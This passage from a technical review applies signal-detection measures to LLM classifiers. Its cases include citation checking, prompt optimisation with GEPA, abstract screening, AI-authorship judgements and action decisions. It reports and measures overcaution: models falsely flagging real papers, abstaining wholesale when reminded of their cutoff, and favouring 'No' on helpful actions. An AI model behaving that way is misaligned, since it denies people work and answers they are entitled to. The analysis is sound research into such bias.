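| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.60; 1.05 | −0.85; 1.03 | −0.83; 1.06 | −0.87; 0.81 |

The default prompt was the most conservative of the four for every model. Removing the list of faults lowered the criterion by between 0.24 and 0.48, while d′ rose in one model and fell in the others. A prompt that lists many possible faults but doesn't describe what makes a reference valid may push models towards finding a fault. The sample contained only 69 real references, so each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.25 to 0.35, and most of the differences in d′ could be noise.

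When the prompt encouraged abstention, Sonnet's abstentions rose only from 4.7% to 8.7%, but its false flags fell from 12.1% to 1.5% and its detection rate fell from 90.9% to 66.7%. Abstentions don't count towards those rates, so the model must have changed many verdicts from "hallucinated" to "valid". The instruction therefore made it more permissive even when it didn't abstain.

GPT-5.1 abstained much more under the same wording, on 19.3% of references instead of none. Its d′ rose from 1.16 to 1.52, but some of that increase may come from leaving out the references that were hardest for it to classify.

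The four models ranked in nearly the same order under every prompt, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. A comparison of models can therefore be fairly stable even when their error rates depend heavily on the prompt.

### GEPA on Claude Haiku 4.5

Those four wordings were written by hand. Kim and colleagues also used GEPA, the optimiser from the clinical-trial study, to revise the default prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of real references accepted. UNCERTAIN verdicts scored zero. GEPA chose among prompts using 200 references from the first test set. The results below come from the second set, which GEPA did not use.

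| | Default prompt | GEPA prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references flagged | 87.1% | 74.6% |
| Real references flagged | 46.8% | 22.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.702 | 0.761 |
| d′ | 1.21 | 1.42 |
| c | 0.53 | −0.05 |

For the default prompt, the hit rate (H) is 1 − 0.468 = 0.532 and the false-alarm rate (FA) is 1 − 0.871 = 0.129. These give z(H) = 0.08 and z(FA) = −1.13, so d′ = 1.21 and c = 0.53. The same calculation for the GEPA prompt uses H = 0.776 and FA = 0.254.

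Here optimisation removed excess caution, whereas Li and colleagues suspected it of adding caution in clinical trials. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. If the two-normal model holds, balanced accuracy is highest at a criterion of zero, and the search ended almost exactly there. Hedging also earned no credit here, but "unclear" was the right answer for a third of the clinical-trial examples, so a prompt that encouraged it could score well.

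The new prompt also improved discrimination, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it moved the threshold. With d′ fixed at 1.21, a criterion of zero would have raised balanced accuracy to only about 0.728, a change that accounts for less than half of the actual gain. The rest corresponds to the rise in d′. That rise of 0.21 has a standard error of about 0.14 if the two runs are treated as independent samples, but the true error is probably smaller because both prompts classified the same references. The change in the criterion, 0.57, is far too large to be sampling noise.

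The second test set has 312 real and 519 fabricated references. The GEPA prompt cleared about 76 more of the real ones, but also about 65 more of the fabricated ones. This could be a very good trade for a conference. If 2% of references were fabricated, the prompt would raise about 240 fewer false flags per 1,000 references and miss two or three more fabrications.

Even with an optimised prompt, Haiku did not perform as well as Opus 4.7 with the default prompt, which detected 90.0% of the fabrications and flagged 20.5% of the real references (d′ = 2.11). Kim and colleagues conclude that prompt optimisation could not close the gap between the two models, but they optimised the prompt for only one small model and did not optimise it for the larger one.

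A threshold can also move when the prompt stays the same. Between May and September 2026, with the same prompt and settings, Opus 4.7's detection rate on the first test set rose from 75.2% to 90.6% and its false flags rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. Its criterion went from −0.39 to 0.15, a shift nearly as large as the one GEPA produced in Haiku. Kim and colleagues attribute the change to the hosted service behind the model's name. Anyone comparing a new prompt with results from a few months ago could mistake this drift for an effect of the revision, so the old prompt needs to be rerun too.

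### Reminders about the training cutoff

Models often flag real papers that appeared after their training data ended. GPT-5.1 flagged 41.1% of the real references in the first test set but 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025. Kim and colleagues tested whether it would help to remind the model that it has a knowledge cutoff and tell it to answer UNCERTAIN if a reference might be newer than that or if it can't confidently recall the paper.

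| Model | False flags on recent references, default → reminder | UNCERTAIN on recent references, with reminder | UNCERTAIN on older references, default → reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% → 0.0% | 94.4% | 0.0% → 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% → 47.0% | 19.2% | 1.2% → 0.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% → 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.2% → 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% → 9.7% | 48.9% | 3.3% → 8.7% |

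The two perfect scores mean very little because the reminder removed false flags mostly by making the models abstain. Of the 448 recent references, GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on about 25 and Qwen3 on one. Both also abstained on most of the older references, which they had previously almost always judged.

Sonnet was more selective, abstaining on nearly half of the recent references but on fewer than 9% of the older ones. The rate of false flags among its remaining verdicts roughly halved. This is closer to justified caution, because the model hedged mainly where it was likely to lack information. A person would still have to check nearly half of the recent references. The published comparison gives no detection rates with the reminder, so it doesn't show whether Sonnet got any better at separating real references from fabricated ones.

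More knowledge reduced false flags without this drawback. GPT-5.4, whose training data ended about 11 months later than GPT-5.1's, flagged 41.3% of the real recent references under the default prompt and never abstained. That rate is still high, and the model flagged 28% of the real papers from 2024, even though they predate its cutoff.

Access to databases gave a more mixed result. On the first test set, GPT-5.1's discrimination (d′) rose from 1.21 to 1.89 when it could search three databases, but its criterion also rose, from 0.38 to 0.89. False flags increased from 41.1% to 47.8% because the model tended to treat a missing match in any one database as proof of fabrication, even though each database lacks many real papers. Rating a trial as risky because its report omits a detail is a similar error.

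### Nine prompts for detecting misuse

Requests for help with cyberattacks can look much like ordinary questions about defending a network, so a stricter detector easily blocks legitimate work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used prompted Gemini models as one type of detector. They tried eight alternatives to their original prompt, saw no significant improvement and kept the original.

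Kramár and colleagues compare their detectors by a weighted sum of false positives and missed attacks, with the heaviest weight on false positives for harmless requests. This sum could easily fail to improve if a new prompt wording traded one kind of error for the other, or if it changed nothing. The lack of improvement is therefore consistent with a pure shift in threshold, but distinguishing the two cases requires both error rates for each prompt.

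### A score that rewards inclusion

In both uses of GEPA so far, the scoring rule may have influenced where the threshold ended up. Susnjak deliberately used the scoring rule to influence the threshold in abstract screening, where a model reads titles and abstracts to decide which studies a systematic review should consider in full. A wrongly excluded study may disappear from the review, while a needless inclusion only wastes someone's time. A correct decision therefore scores 1, a needless inclusion 0.4, and a missed study 0.

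"Include" is the permissive label here. Compared with a correct decision, a missed study costs 1 point, and a needless inclusion that earns partial credit s costs 1 − s. With these costs, the earlier cut-off b / (a + b) means that a record with probability p of being relevant should be included when

p > (1 − s) / (2 − s)

With no partial credit, the cut-off is 0.5. It falls to 0.44 when s is 0.2, to 0.375 when s is 0.4, and to 0.29 when s is 0.6. An optimiser that maximises this score should favour prompts that include more records as s rises.

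The written comments that accompany the score also favor inclusion. After a missed study, the reflection model receives advice to prefer inclusion when uncertain. One resulting prompt contains a fallback instruction to "prefer include rather than exclude" if it is unclear whether a paper was peer-reviewed or duplicates another. GEPA can evidently write permissive fallbacks as well as the strict one in the clinical-trial prompt.

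Susnjak tested the method with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, on a review of software defect prediction in which about 62% of the records were relevant. GEPA used 59 records for training and 59 for validation, which left 1,076 for testing. The table gives averages over five random splits. The false-alarm rates, d′ and c follow from the published recall and the share of records included.

| GEPA budget (full evaluations) | Relevant records included (H) | Irrelevant records included (FA) | d′ | c |
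|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.896 | 0.39 | 1.54 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 0.938 | 0.49 | 1.57 | −0.76 |
| 6 | 0.907 | 0.41 | 1.55 | −0.55 |
| 12 | 0.905 | 0.38 | 1.62 | −0.50 |
| 24 | 0.855 | 0.34 | 1.46 | −0.33 |

The smallest budget made the model more permissive, as the scoring rule encourages. The model found more of the relevant studies and included more irrelevant ones, with almost no change in d′. A budget of 12 gave the best average score, but the gain was small, from 0.847 for the starting prompt to 0.855. The largest budget made the model stricter than it was with the starting prompt, even though the scoring rule encourages the opposite. Susnjak suggests that the longer search may have fitted peculiarities of the 59 validation records.

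Moving the threshold would also have gained little. For a classifier with a d′ of 1.54 and this share of relevant records, the best criterion under the scoring rule is about −0.65, and moving there from −0.49 would raise the score by only about 0.002. A scoring rule can create a strong incentive to move the threshold only when the starting prompt's threshold is far from the best one under that rule, as Haiku's was in citation checking.

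Which prompt scores best can still depend on the size of the partial credit. The next table converts two of the average results into counts per 1,000 records.

| | Starting prompt | GEPA prompt, budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 788 | 776 |
| Irrelevant records included | 147 | 186 |
| Relevant records missed | 65 | 38 |
| Score with partial credit of 0.2 | 0.817 | 0.813 |
| Score with partial credit of 0.4 | 0.847 | 0.850 |

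At a partial credit of 0.2, the starting prompt scores (788 + 0.2 × 147) / 1,000 = 0.817, slightly higher than the GEPA prompt. The two tie at a partial credit of about 0.31, and at 0.4 the GEPA prompt scores higher. The GEPA prompt has the lower accuracy even though it finds 27 more relevant studies in exchange for 39 extra papers to read, a trade most reviewers would probably accept.

These gaps are smaller than the variation between splits, so they illustrate the arithmetic but don't show that either prompt is reliably better. Susnjak also recalculated the scores from stored results without rerunning GEPA. If GEPA had used a partial credit of 0.2 from the start, it might have produced a different prompt.

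### Items that a revision fixes and breaks

Average accuracy can hide how many individual answers a new prompt changes. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) compared the answers to each test item before and after prompt optimisation. They counted recoveries (wrong answers that became right) and regressions (right answers that became wrong). The net change is recoveries minus regressions, and churn is their sum. GPT-5 wrote the revised prompts for two smaller models in five kinds of task.

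| Task and model | Test accuracy | Recoveries | Regressions | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% → 69.4% | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 71.4% → 73.5% | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o-mini | 75.1% → 77.2% | 31 | 23 | +8 |
| Removing private details, GPT-4.1 Mini | 44.7% → 71.1% | 10 | 0 | +10 |

The hearsay task is the closest to the classifiers discussed here, since the model decides whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. The revised prompt raised GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy by two points, or one item out of 49, but it changed 13 answers, six of them from right to wrong. By contrast, the revised prompt for removing private details fixed ten items and broke none, so some revisions improve results without an obvious trade-off.

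Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, but this is unlikely to explain so many changes. When Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 three times with one prompt on 150 references, only one label changed. Switching from their default wording to another changed 17.4% of verdicts on average across the four models.

The Haiku result shows how a shift in threshold produces churn. On the second test set, Haiku's plain accuracy rose by only about 1.3 percentage points, from 74.4% to 75.7%, but the new error rates imply that at least 141 verdicts changed between right and wrong, for a net gain of about 11 correct verdicts. Haiku improved on real references and got worse on fabricated ones. A threshold shift produces this pattern, so counts of recoveries and regressions are much more informative when researchers report them separately for each gold label. Mitra and Mahmud report them only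 for each task as a whole, so it is unclear whether the hearsay prompts moved a threshold or both fixed and introduced errors under each label.

Prompt selection can also make a revision look better than it is. Across 17 revised prompts, the average gain was 7.9 percentage points on the validation examples and 5.2 on the test examples. Three of the 12 prompts that improved on the validation examples did worse on the test examples. Haiku's gain in balanced accuracy also shrank, from 0.100 on the references GEPA used for selection to 0.059 on new ones.

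Mitra and Mahmud tried to reduce regressions by showing the optimiser which items its last revision had fixed or broken. In an exploratory test on the hearsay task, this feedback was associated with about 40% less churn on the examples used to write the revisions, but accuracy on the test items did not improve.

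## Stated base rates in judging whether a text is AI-written

A classifier's threshold should depend on the base rate, because a label that fits most of the items needs less evidence. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether models follow this principle when they judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Some prompts stated what share of the texts came from an AI, and Laubrock measured how far the answers moved.

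The study covers six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each in two versions. The base version has learned only to continue text. The assistant version is the base model after post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, or training the model to imitate example dialogues. Both versions judged three sets of German texts: 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles, and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Each set mixed human texts with AI texts on the same topics.

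The prompt asked for one word, "human" or "AI", so the models had no hedged label. Instead of collecting that word, Laubrock read the probabilities the model gave to the two answers and calculated a decision variable:

dv = ln P("AI") − ln P("human")

The log-odds of "AI" versus "human" are measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. At zero the two answers are equally likely, and at 1 nat "AI" is about 2.7 times as likely as "human".

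A graded score like this lets researchers measure discriminability without choosing a threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text has a higher dv than a randomly chosen human text. For two normal distributions with equal spread, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), so d′ = √2 · z(AUC). Laubrock calculated the criterion, c, separately, from the labels the model would give if it answered "AI" whenever dv was above zero. Because "AI" counts as the positive answer, a positive c means a lean towards "human".

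### Evidence inside the model and in its answers

Laubrock trained probes to find out what the models represent internally. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes while processing the prompt) and predicts who wrote the text. The table compares the probes' d′ on texts held out from training with the range of d′ in the six models' own answers to the same plain prompt.

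| Texts | Probes (median) | Answers, base models | Answers, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The activations contained plenty of information that the answers didn't reflect. It was fairly ordinary, since a classifier using only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages.

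The negative values mean that human texts tended to get more evidence for "AI" than AI texts did, which a badly placed threshold cannot explain. The models may have applied a rule that works for some texts but misleads on others. Probes trained on the newspaper segments also ranked the chat messages the wrong way round in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, with a d′ of about −0.5.

In other tasks the threshold does explain most of the gap. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied yes-or-no judgements of validity and found that the log-odds already ranked the items well. Correcting a single bias term raised accuracy from 50% to 81% in a 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 85% to 94% in an 8-billion-parameter one. Across 90 prompt configurations of five models, the answers closely followed the size of this bias, while the ranking barely changed.

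Laubrock's pilot test of commercial models seems to show both a badly placed threshold and poor ranking. None of the four models labelled more than 16% of the AI-written chat messages "AI" with any of the five prompts. GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings ranked the messages worse than chance (AUC of 0.20 to 0.34). Claude Opus 4.6's ratings ranked them fairly well (AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, or a d′ of 0.7 to 1.8), even though Opus recognised at most 14% of the messages it had written itself. A different threshold would therefore help Opus but not GPT-5.4-mini.

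### How far a stated share should move the answer

Let π be the share of texts that an AI wrote. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds for a particular text:

ln [P(AI | text) / P(human | text)] = ln [P(text | AI) / P(text | human)] + ln [π / (1 − π)]

The first term on the right is the evidence in the text, and the second is the base rate. Stating a different share changes only the second term. Raising it from 20% to 80% should therefore move the log-odds by

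ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2 ln 4 = ln 16 ≈ 2.77 nats

A change in the stated base rate should multiply the odds that a text is AI-written by the same factor for every text. If, judging by content alone, a text is twice as likely to come from an AI as from a person, the probability that an AI wrote it is 33% when AI texts make up a fifth of the set and 89% when they make up four fifths.

The formula also shows where the threshold should go. In the two-normal model, a text with evidence x has a log-likelihood ratio of d′(x − d′/2). If both errors are equally bad, the best threshold is the point where the total log-odds are zero, which gives

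c = −ln [π / (1 − π)] / d′

For a judge with a d′ of 2, raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% should lower c from 0.69 to −0.69. A judge with a d′ of 1 should move c twice as far, because weaker evidence is less often enough to outweigh the base rate. When d′ is close to zero, the best policy is to give every text the more common label. It is therefore reasonable for a model that can't tell the texts apart to answer "AI" every time if the prompt says 80% are AI-written.

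### Saturated answers

Laubrock compared the two stated shares in 72 cases (six models, two versions, three sets of texts and two orders of the answer options). The criterion moved in 48 of them, always towards "AI", and the average absolute shift over all 72 was 1.19. d′ changed by 0.14 on average, with no consistent direction.

In the other 24 cases the criterion stayed put because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at both shares. Laubrock calls a condition saturated when one answer covers at least 98% of the texts. Saturation hides the threshold because c depends only on whether each dv is above or below zero. Suppose a model answers "human" to all 119 human and all 119 AI textbook summaries. With the usual correction, H and FA are both 0.5/120, so c is 2.64. A prompt that raised every dv from −10 to −1 would leave c unchanged.

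The 14 comparisons without saturation are the cleaner test of whether a stated base rate shifts the threshold. The criterion moved reliably in all 14, whereas d′ changed reliably in only three, and its average change across all 14 was 0.10. This is good support for treating threshold and discriminability as separate properties, although the separation isn't perfect.

The same problem can arise with hedged labels. If a classifier answers "unclear" for every trial, its labels don't show how close it was to answering "low". A revised prompt might move it much closer without changing any labels, and a slightly stronger revision might then change most of them at once. The log-odds would show the movement in both cases.

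### The effect of post-training

The next table shows the average change in the log-odds and the criterion when the stated share rises from 20% to 80%. The ideal shift in log-odds is 2.77.

| Model | Log-odds, base | Log-odds, post-trained | Criterion, base | Criterion, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 10.65 | 0.42 | 3.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 10.93 | 1.67 | 2.93 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 | 6.25 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
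| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 5.39 | 1.09 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 3.67 | 1.73 | 0.07 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 | 1.21 | 0.93 | 0.10 |

The change in the stated share should multiply the odds by 16. In all six base models, the log-odds moved only 6% to 51% as far as they should. After post-training, they moved 1.3 to 3.9 times as far as they should in five of the six. In Gemma 3 4B, the change multiplied the odds by about 1.2 in the base version and by about 42,000 in the post-trained version. The last two columns differ so much because of saturation. For example, the log-odds of post-trained Qwen3 moved by 3.67 nats, but its criterion hardly changed.

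Part of the contrast between the versions comes from scale, because post-trained models generally give more extreme log-odds. Among texts of the same class, the standard deviation of dv was 0.21 to 0.53 nats in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 nats in the post-trained ones. The stated share moved dv by 0.9 to 3.3 of these standard deviations in the base models and by 2.0 to 5.3 in the post-trained models. This relative effect was still larger after post-training in five families, but the increase was much smaller than in the raw figures. The ideal of 2.77 also assumes that dv is the model's actual belief about the text, which is doubtful for base models that put only about half of their probability on the two answer words.

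The wording mattered too. Naming the human share first ("about 80% human and 20% AI" instead of "about 20% AI and 80% human") cut the shift in post-trained Gemma 3 4B from 10.65 to 5.61 nats, and in OLMo 2 from 5.39 to 4.37. Across all the models, adding a sentence that gave the share as 50% moved the criterion by 0.42 on average, and swapping the order of the two answer options moved it by 0.78. The OLMo 2 base model called 89% of the chat messages "AI" with one order and none with the other.

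In the post-trained models, the shift also varied between texts, with a standard deviation of up to 3.14 nats, so stating the share did not simply move the threshold by a fixed amount. Laubrock speculates that these models treat the sentence more as a hint about the expected answer than as background information. Stating the base rate in a prompt to correct a misplaced threshold should therefore move it in the right direction, but by an unpredictable amount. Software that can read the log-odds could instead add the base-rate term outside the model. This avoids the problem of wording but still requires well-calibrated log-odds.

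Post-training also lowered the d′ of the answers on the plain prompt, by 0.34 on average, and d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. Laubrock traced the change by copying internal states from one version of a model into the other. In the middle layers of Apertus, copying the base model's states for the text left the fine-tuned model at chance on the textbook summaries. Copying the base model's states for the question after the text restored a d′ of 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43. From that depth onwards, the two versions differed mainly in how they used the text to answer the question.

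Post-training can also improve a model's ability to make a judgement. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost every negated statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", with criteria of 2.6 and 3.0 (counting "True" as positive). Their sensitivity (d′) was 0.80 and −0.88, so a new threshold alone would not have fixed Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, d′ rose to 3.36 and 4.54. The fine-tuning data contained thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false, but Laubrock found none asking who had written a text.

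Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgements of news articles. With correct labels, d′ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chat messages. With random labels, the criterion ranged from −1.10 to 2.33, depending on the random seed. Labelled examples can evidently change both a model's ranking of texts and its threshold, and a threshold learned from uninformative examples may be arbitrary.

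### Evenly split training examples

A set of training examples has a base rate even if no prompt states it. In the evenly split examples that Li and colleagues gave GEPA, one third were "low", so the log-odds of that label were ln(1/2) = −0.69. In the test set for selective reporting, 89% of the labels were "low", so the log-odds were ln(0.89/0.11) = 2.09. The gap is about 2.78 nats, almost exactly the change in log-odds between base rates of 20% and 80% in the authorship study. For sequence generation, where 65% of the test labels were "low", the gap is about 1.31 nats.

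These gaps are large enough to change which label is best. If a trial report leaves a 30% chance of "low" when a third of all trials deserve that label, the same report would leave an 87% chance given the proportion of "low" labels in the selective-reporting test set, and a 61% chance given the proportion in the sequence-generation set. A prompt suited to the even split would not label this trial "low", although "low" would be the best answer in both test sets. The even split is therefore a possible cause of the excess "unclear" labels, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

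These figures compare "low" with the other two labels combined. Between "low" and "unclear" alone, the training odds were even, and the gaps shrink to 2.09 nats for selective reporting and 0.84 nats for sequence generation.

If the prompts had set the threshold at the best point for the training mix, the criterion would be 0.69/d′ in every domain. As a rough check based on the published results, the table compares this value with the Mistral pair's measured criterion.

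| Domain | Test labels "low" | Gap in nats | c expected from the even split | c measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 65% | 1.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Allocation concealment | 47% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Blinding of participants | 42% | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1.08 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 55% | 0.89 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Incomplete outcome data | 71% | 1.59 | 1.87 | 1.14 |
| Other bias | 52% | 0.77 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
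| Selective reporting | 89% | 2.78 | none, as d′ is negative | −0.05 |

The even split could explain all of the modest caution in sequence generation, but only about a third of the criterion in participant blinding, which the strict rule about blinding explains better. We can conclude little from the selective-reporting result because its d′ is negative. The expected values for incomplete data and other bias are unreliable because calculating them means dividing by a very small d′.

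It's also uncertain how much the label mix affects an optimised prompt. Models that read labelled examples directly do seem to be influenced by it. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) tested TabPFN, which classifies rows of a table after reading other rows with their labels. It varied the share of one class in the labelled rows from 5% to 50%, and the threshold with the best balanced accuracy followed that share, as Bayes' rule implies. For LLMs, *Prompt Balance Matters* (2025) cites a benchmark on scoring short answers in which unbalanced examples skewed predictions towards the over-represented class.

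The mix of examples has a less direct influence with GEPA, because the rating model receives a rewritten prompt and not the whole set of examples. The mix could still affect which prompt GEPA selects. Eight of the 12 validation examples had a label other than "low", so a prompt that was too strict could lose at most four points, while one that was too lenient could lose eight. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) also ran GEPA with a score that counted correct labels. It partly attributes GEPA's weaker results on a very unbalanced set of hospital readmissions to a search that didn't account for the imbalance.

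### An experiment on the label mix

A direct test would keep the models, starting prompt, budget and scoring function fixed and vary only the share of "low" examples in the training and validation sets. For sequence generation, the share would be one third in one arm and 65% in another. Both arms should draw from the same pool, so that their "low" examples are equally hard. Each arm would need far more than 12 validation examples to represent its share accurately, and several GEPA runs, because runs with identical settings produced prompts with different thresholds. The test should also include the starting prompt, to show whether optimisation added any caution.

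If the label mix sets the threshold, the criterion should fall as the share of "low" rises, while d′ stays about the same. With the Mistral pair's d′ of 2.16, the formula predicts that the criterion will fall from 0.32 to −0.29. The model would then clear about 59 of the 65 deserving trials instead of 50, and seven or eight of the 35 others instead of three. The fall in the criterion is about two and a half standard errors even if we treat the two sets of ratings as independent, so the existing 100 trials would probably be enough to detect it. If the criterion did not fall, the strict rules, the fallback instruction or the model itself would be more likely causes.

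A third arm could keep the even split but weight each example's score by how common its label is in the test set. For sequence generation, the weights would be 1.95 for "low", 0.84 for "unclear" and 0.21 for "high". Comparing this arm with the others would separate the effect of the score from that of the examples the reflection model reads.

The researchers could also remove the threshold from the search. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) describes a GEPA-style search that fits class biases or cut-offs before it scores each prompt, whereas standard GEPA scores the label the model picks. Such a search should favour prompts that separate the trials better, and the researchers could then set the cut-off to suit the base rate and penalties.

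Participant blinding would be a useful second domain, because discriminability is also high there and the formula predicts only a small effect. Selective reporting would be a poor choice despite its large gap, because when a model can't discriminate, a score weighted to match the test labels favours a prompt that makes it answer "low" every time. The gold labels for selective reporting also look lenient by Cochrane's criteria, so a prompt that matched their base rate might only reproduce the reviewers' leniency.

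## Decisions to act and the preference for answering "No"

A classifier may withhold the permissive label too often even when neither the base rate nor the wording of the prompt justifies this. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, looked for this caution by asking language models whether to take an action, such as using a tool. "Yes" is the permissive answer and is correct for exactly half of the questions.

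### The FlipAct questions

The FlipAct test has 1,880 questions about everyday physical problems. In one, a person uses a humidifier to bring a very dry room back to normal, and the model has to answer whether this is a wise choice.

A rule computes the correct answer. The state of the room is a whole number v, with 0 as normal. A tool changes it by δμ, where δ is the direction of the effect (+1 or −1) and μ is its size, from 1 to 3. The evidence for acting is how much closer to normal the tool brings the room:

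ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

"Yes" is correct when ΔU is above zero. The questions come in sets of four, with two tools and two states:

| | Humidifier (+2) | Industrial dehumidifier (−3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (v = −2) | ΔU = +2, Yes | ΔU = −3, No |
| Dangerously wet room (v = +3) | ΔU = −2, No | ΔU = +3, Yes |

All four questions require the same knowledge of the tools, so a model that knows what a humidifier does must still determine the state of the room to answer them. A score of zero means the tool overshoots, as an ice bath would for someone who is only slightly hot, and the rule counts this as "No".

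Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(Yes | ΔU) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(ΔU − τ)])

The slope a measures discriminability, and τ is the score at which the curve crosses 50%. A positive τ means the model answers "Yes" less often than the rule warrants. Unlike the criterion c, τ is measured from a zero point that the rule sets, which is the same for every model.

### Caution under the usual wording

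The study covered 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 21 models had a well-determined threshold within the range of the scores. Of these, 18 were conservative, and for 16 the whole uncertainty interval lay above zero.

| ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of "Yes" answers | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

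The models' answers depended on whether a tool would make things worse, but hardly on how much it would help. For nine of the 21 models, the share of "Yes" answers never reached 50%, so τ is extrapolated, and its sign and rank are more reliable than its exact value.

A large τ can also reflect weak discriminability. In these data, τ is close to 3.22 c/d′ − 0.09. A model with the median rates for helpful and harmful actions (H = 0.47 and FA = 0.15) has a d′ of 0.96, a c of 0.56 and a τ of about 1.8. Halving d′ while keeping c the same would raise τ to about 3.6.

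The caution appears to come mainly from the model, not from the word "wise" in the prompt. Dong and colleagues tried five other wordings on 16 models, such as asking whether the tool was "appropriate" or whether they "would recommend" it. All 16 stayed conservative under four of these wordings, and 15 did under the fifth. The median change in τ was a drop of 0.08 to 0.87, so wording affected the amount of caution but rarely removed it. By contrast, two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters had thresholds of 2.18 and −1.10 under the same prompt.

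Answering without reasoning may contribute to the preference for "No". Turning reasoning on lowered τ by about one unit in four Qwen models but had much less effect on three other models. For example, Qwen3.5-27B rejected a rivet gun for a joint that was coming apart when it answered without reasoning, but accepted it with reasoning because riveting is a standard repair.

Some of the caution may also be justified, because the rule that sets the gold labels is lenient. It accepts any tool that brings the situation closer to normal, even if the tool has side effects or there are better alternatives. A careful person might reject an ice bath for someone who is very hot, but no people took the test for comparison.

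### Reversing the question

A model can also look conservative simply because it tends to answer "No" however the question is worded. To check for this, Dong and colleagues asked 16 models the same questions in reverse, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "No" meant the person should act. This tendency raises the measured threshold under the usual wording and lowers it under the reversed wording.

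Let τ_d be the threshold on the evidence and b the preference for "No", in the same units. The usual wording then gives τ₁ = τ_d + b, and the reversed wording gives τ₂ = τ_d − b. Half the sum and half the difference separate the two:

τ_d = (τ₁ + τ₂) / 2

b = (τ₁ − τ₂) / 2

The table shows this calculation for three models. The reversed thresholds are averages over three wordings, calculated from the published values of τ_d and b.

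| Model | Usual wording, τ₁ | Reversed wording, τ₂ | Threshold on the evidence, τ_d | Preference for "No", b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2.62 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| phi-4 | 1.45 | 2.93 | 2.19 | −0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | 3.24 |

For Qwen3-14B, half the sum is (2.62 + 1.46)/2 = 2.04 and half the difference is (2.62 − 1.46)/2 = 0.58, so most of its caution comes from a strict threshold. Phi-4 leans towards "Yes", so the usual wording understates its caution. Qwen3.5-27B looks very cautious under one wording and very permissive under the other because it mostly answers "No" to both. Its two thresholds lie outside the range of the scores, so the size of b is uncertain, but the change of sign is clear.

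In four of the 16 models (three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B), the preference for "No" accounted for most of the apparent caution. The other 12 were still conservative without it. The evidence is good for seven of these, whose thresholds stayed positive under all three reversed wordings. The remaining five gave mixed results or answers that the curve couldn't fit reliably. One of these was Qwen3-8B, where b (1.39) was larger than τ_d (0.95). JEV, a closed model, was also conservative (τ = 1.35), even though it returns only a probability and so can't favor an answer word.

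Larger models also lean towards "No". *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) asked eight models moral questions in six languages and calculated a similar half-difference. Every model, including Claude Opus 5, leaned towards "no" in every language. On average, a given judgement was 22 percentage points less common when it required a "yes" than when it required a "no". On logic questions, however, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no".

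Models sometimes answer "No" because they are uncertain. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that the preference for "No" was strongest when a model lacked the relevant knowledge. They then added "Unanswerable" as an option. On unfamiliar questions whose correct answer was "Yes", Qwen2.5-7B switched to the new option for 94% of the items where it had said "No", but for only 30% of those where it had said "Yes". A high b may therefore include uncertainty that the model had no other way to express.

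### Steering the threshold

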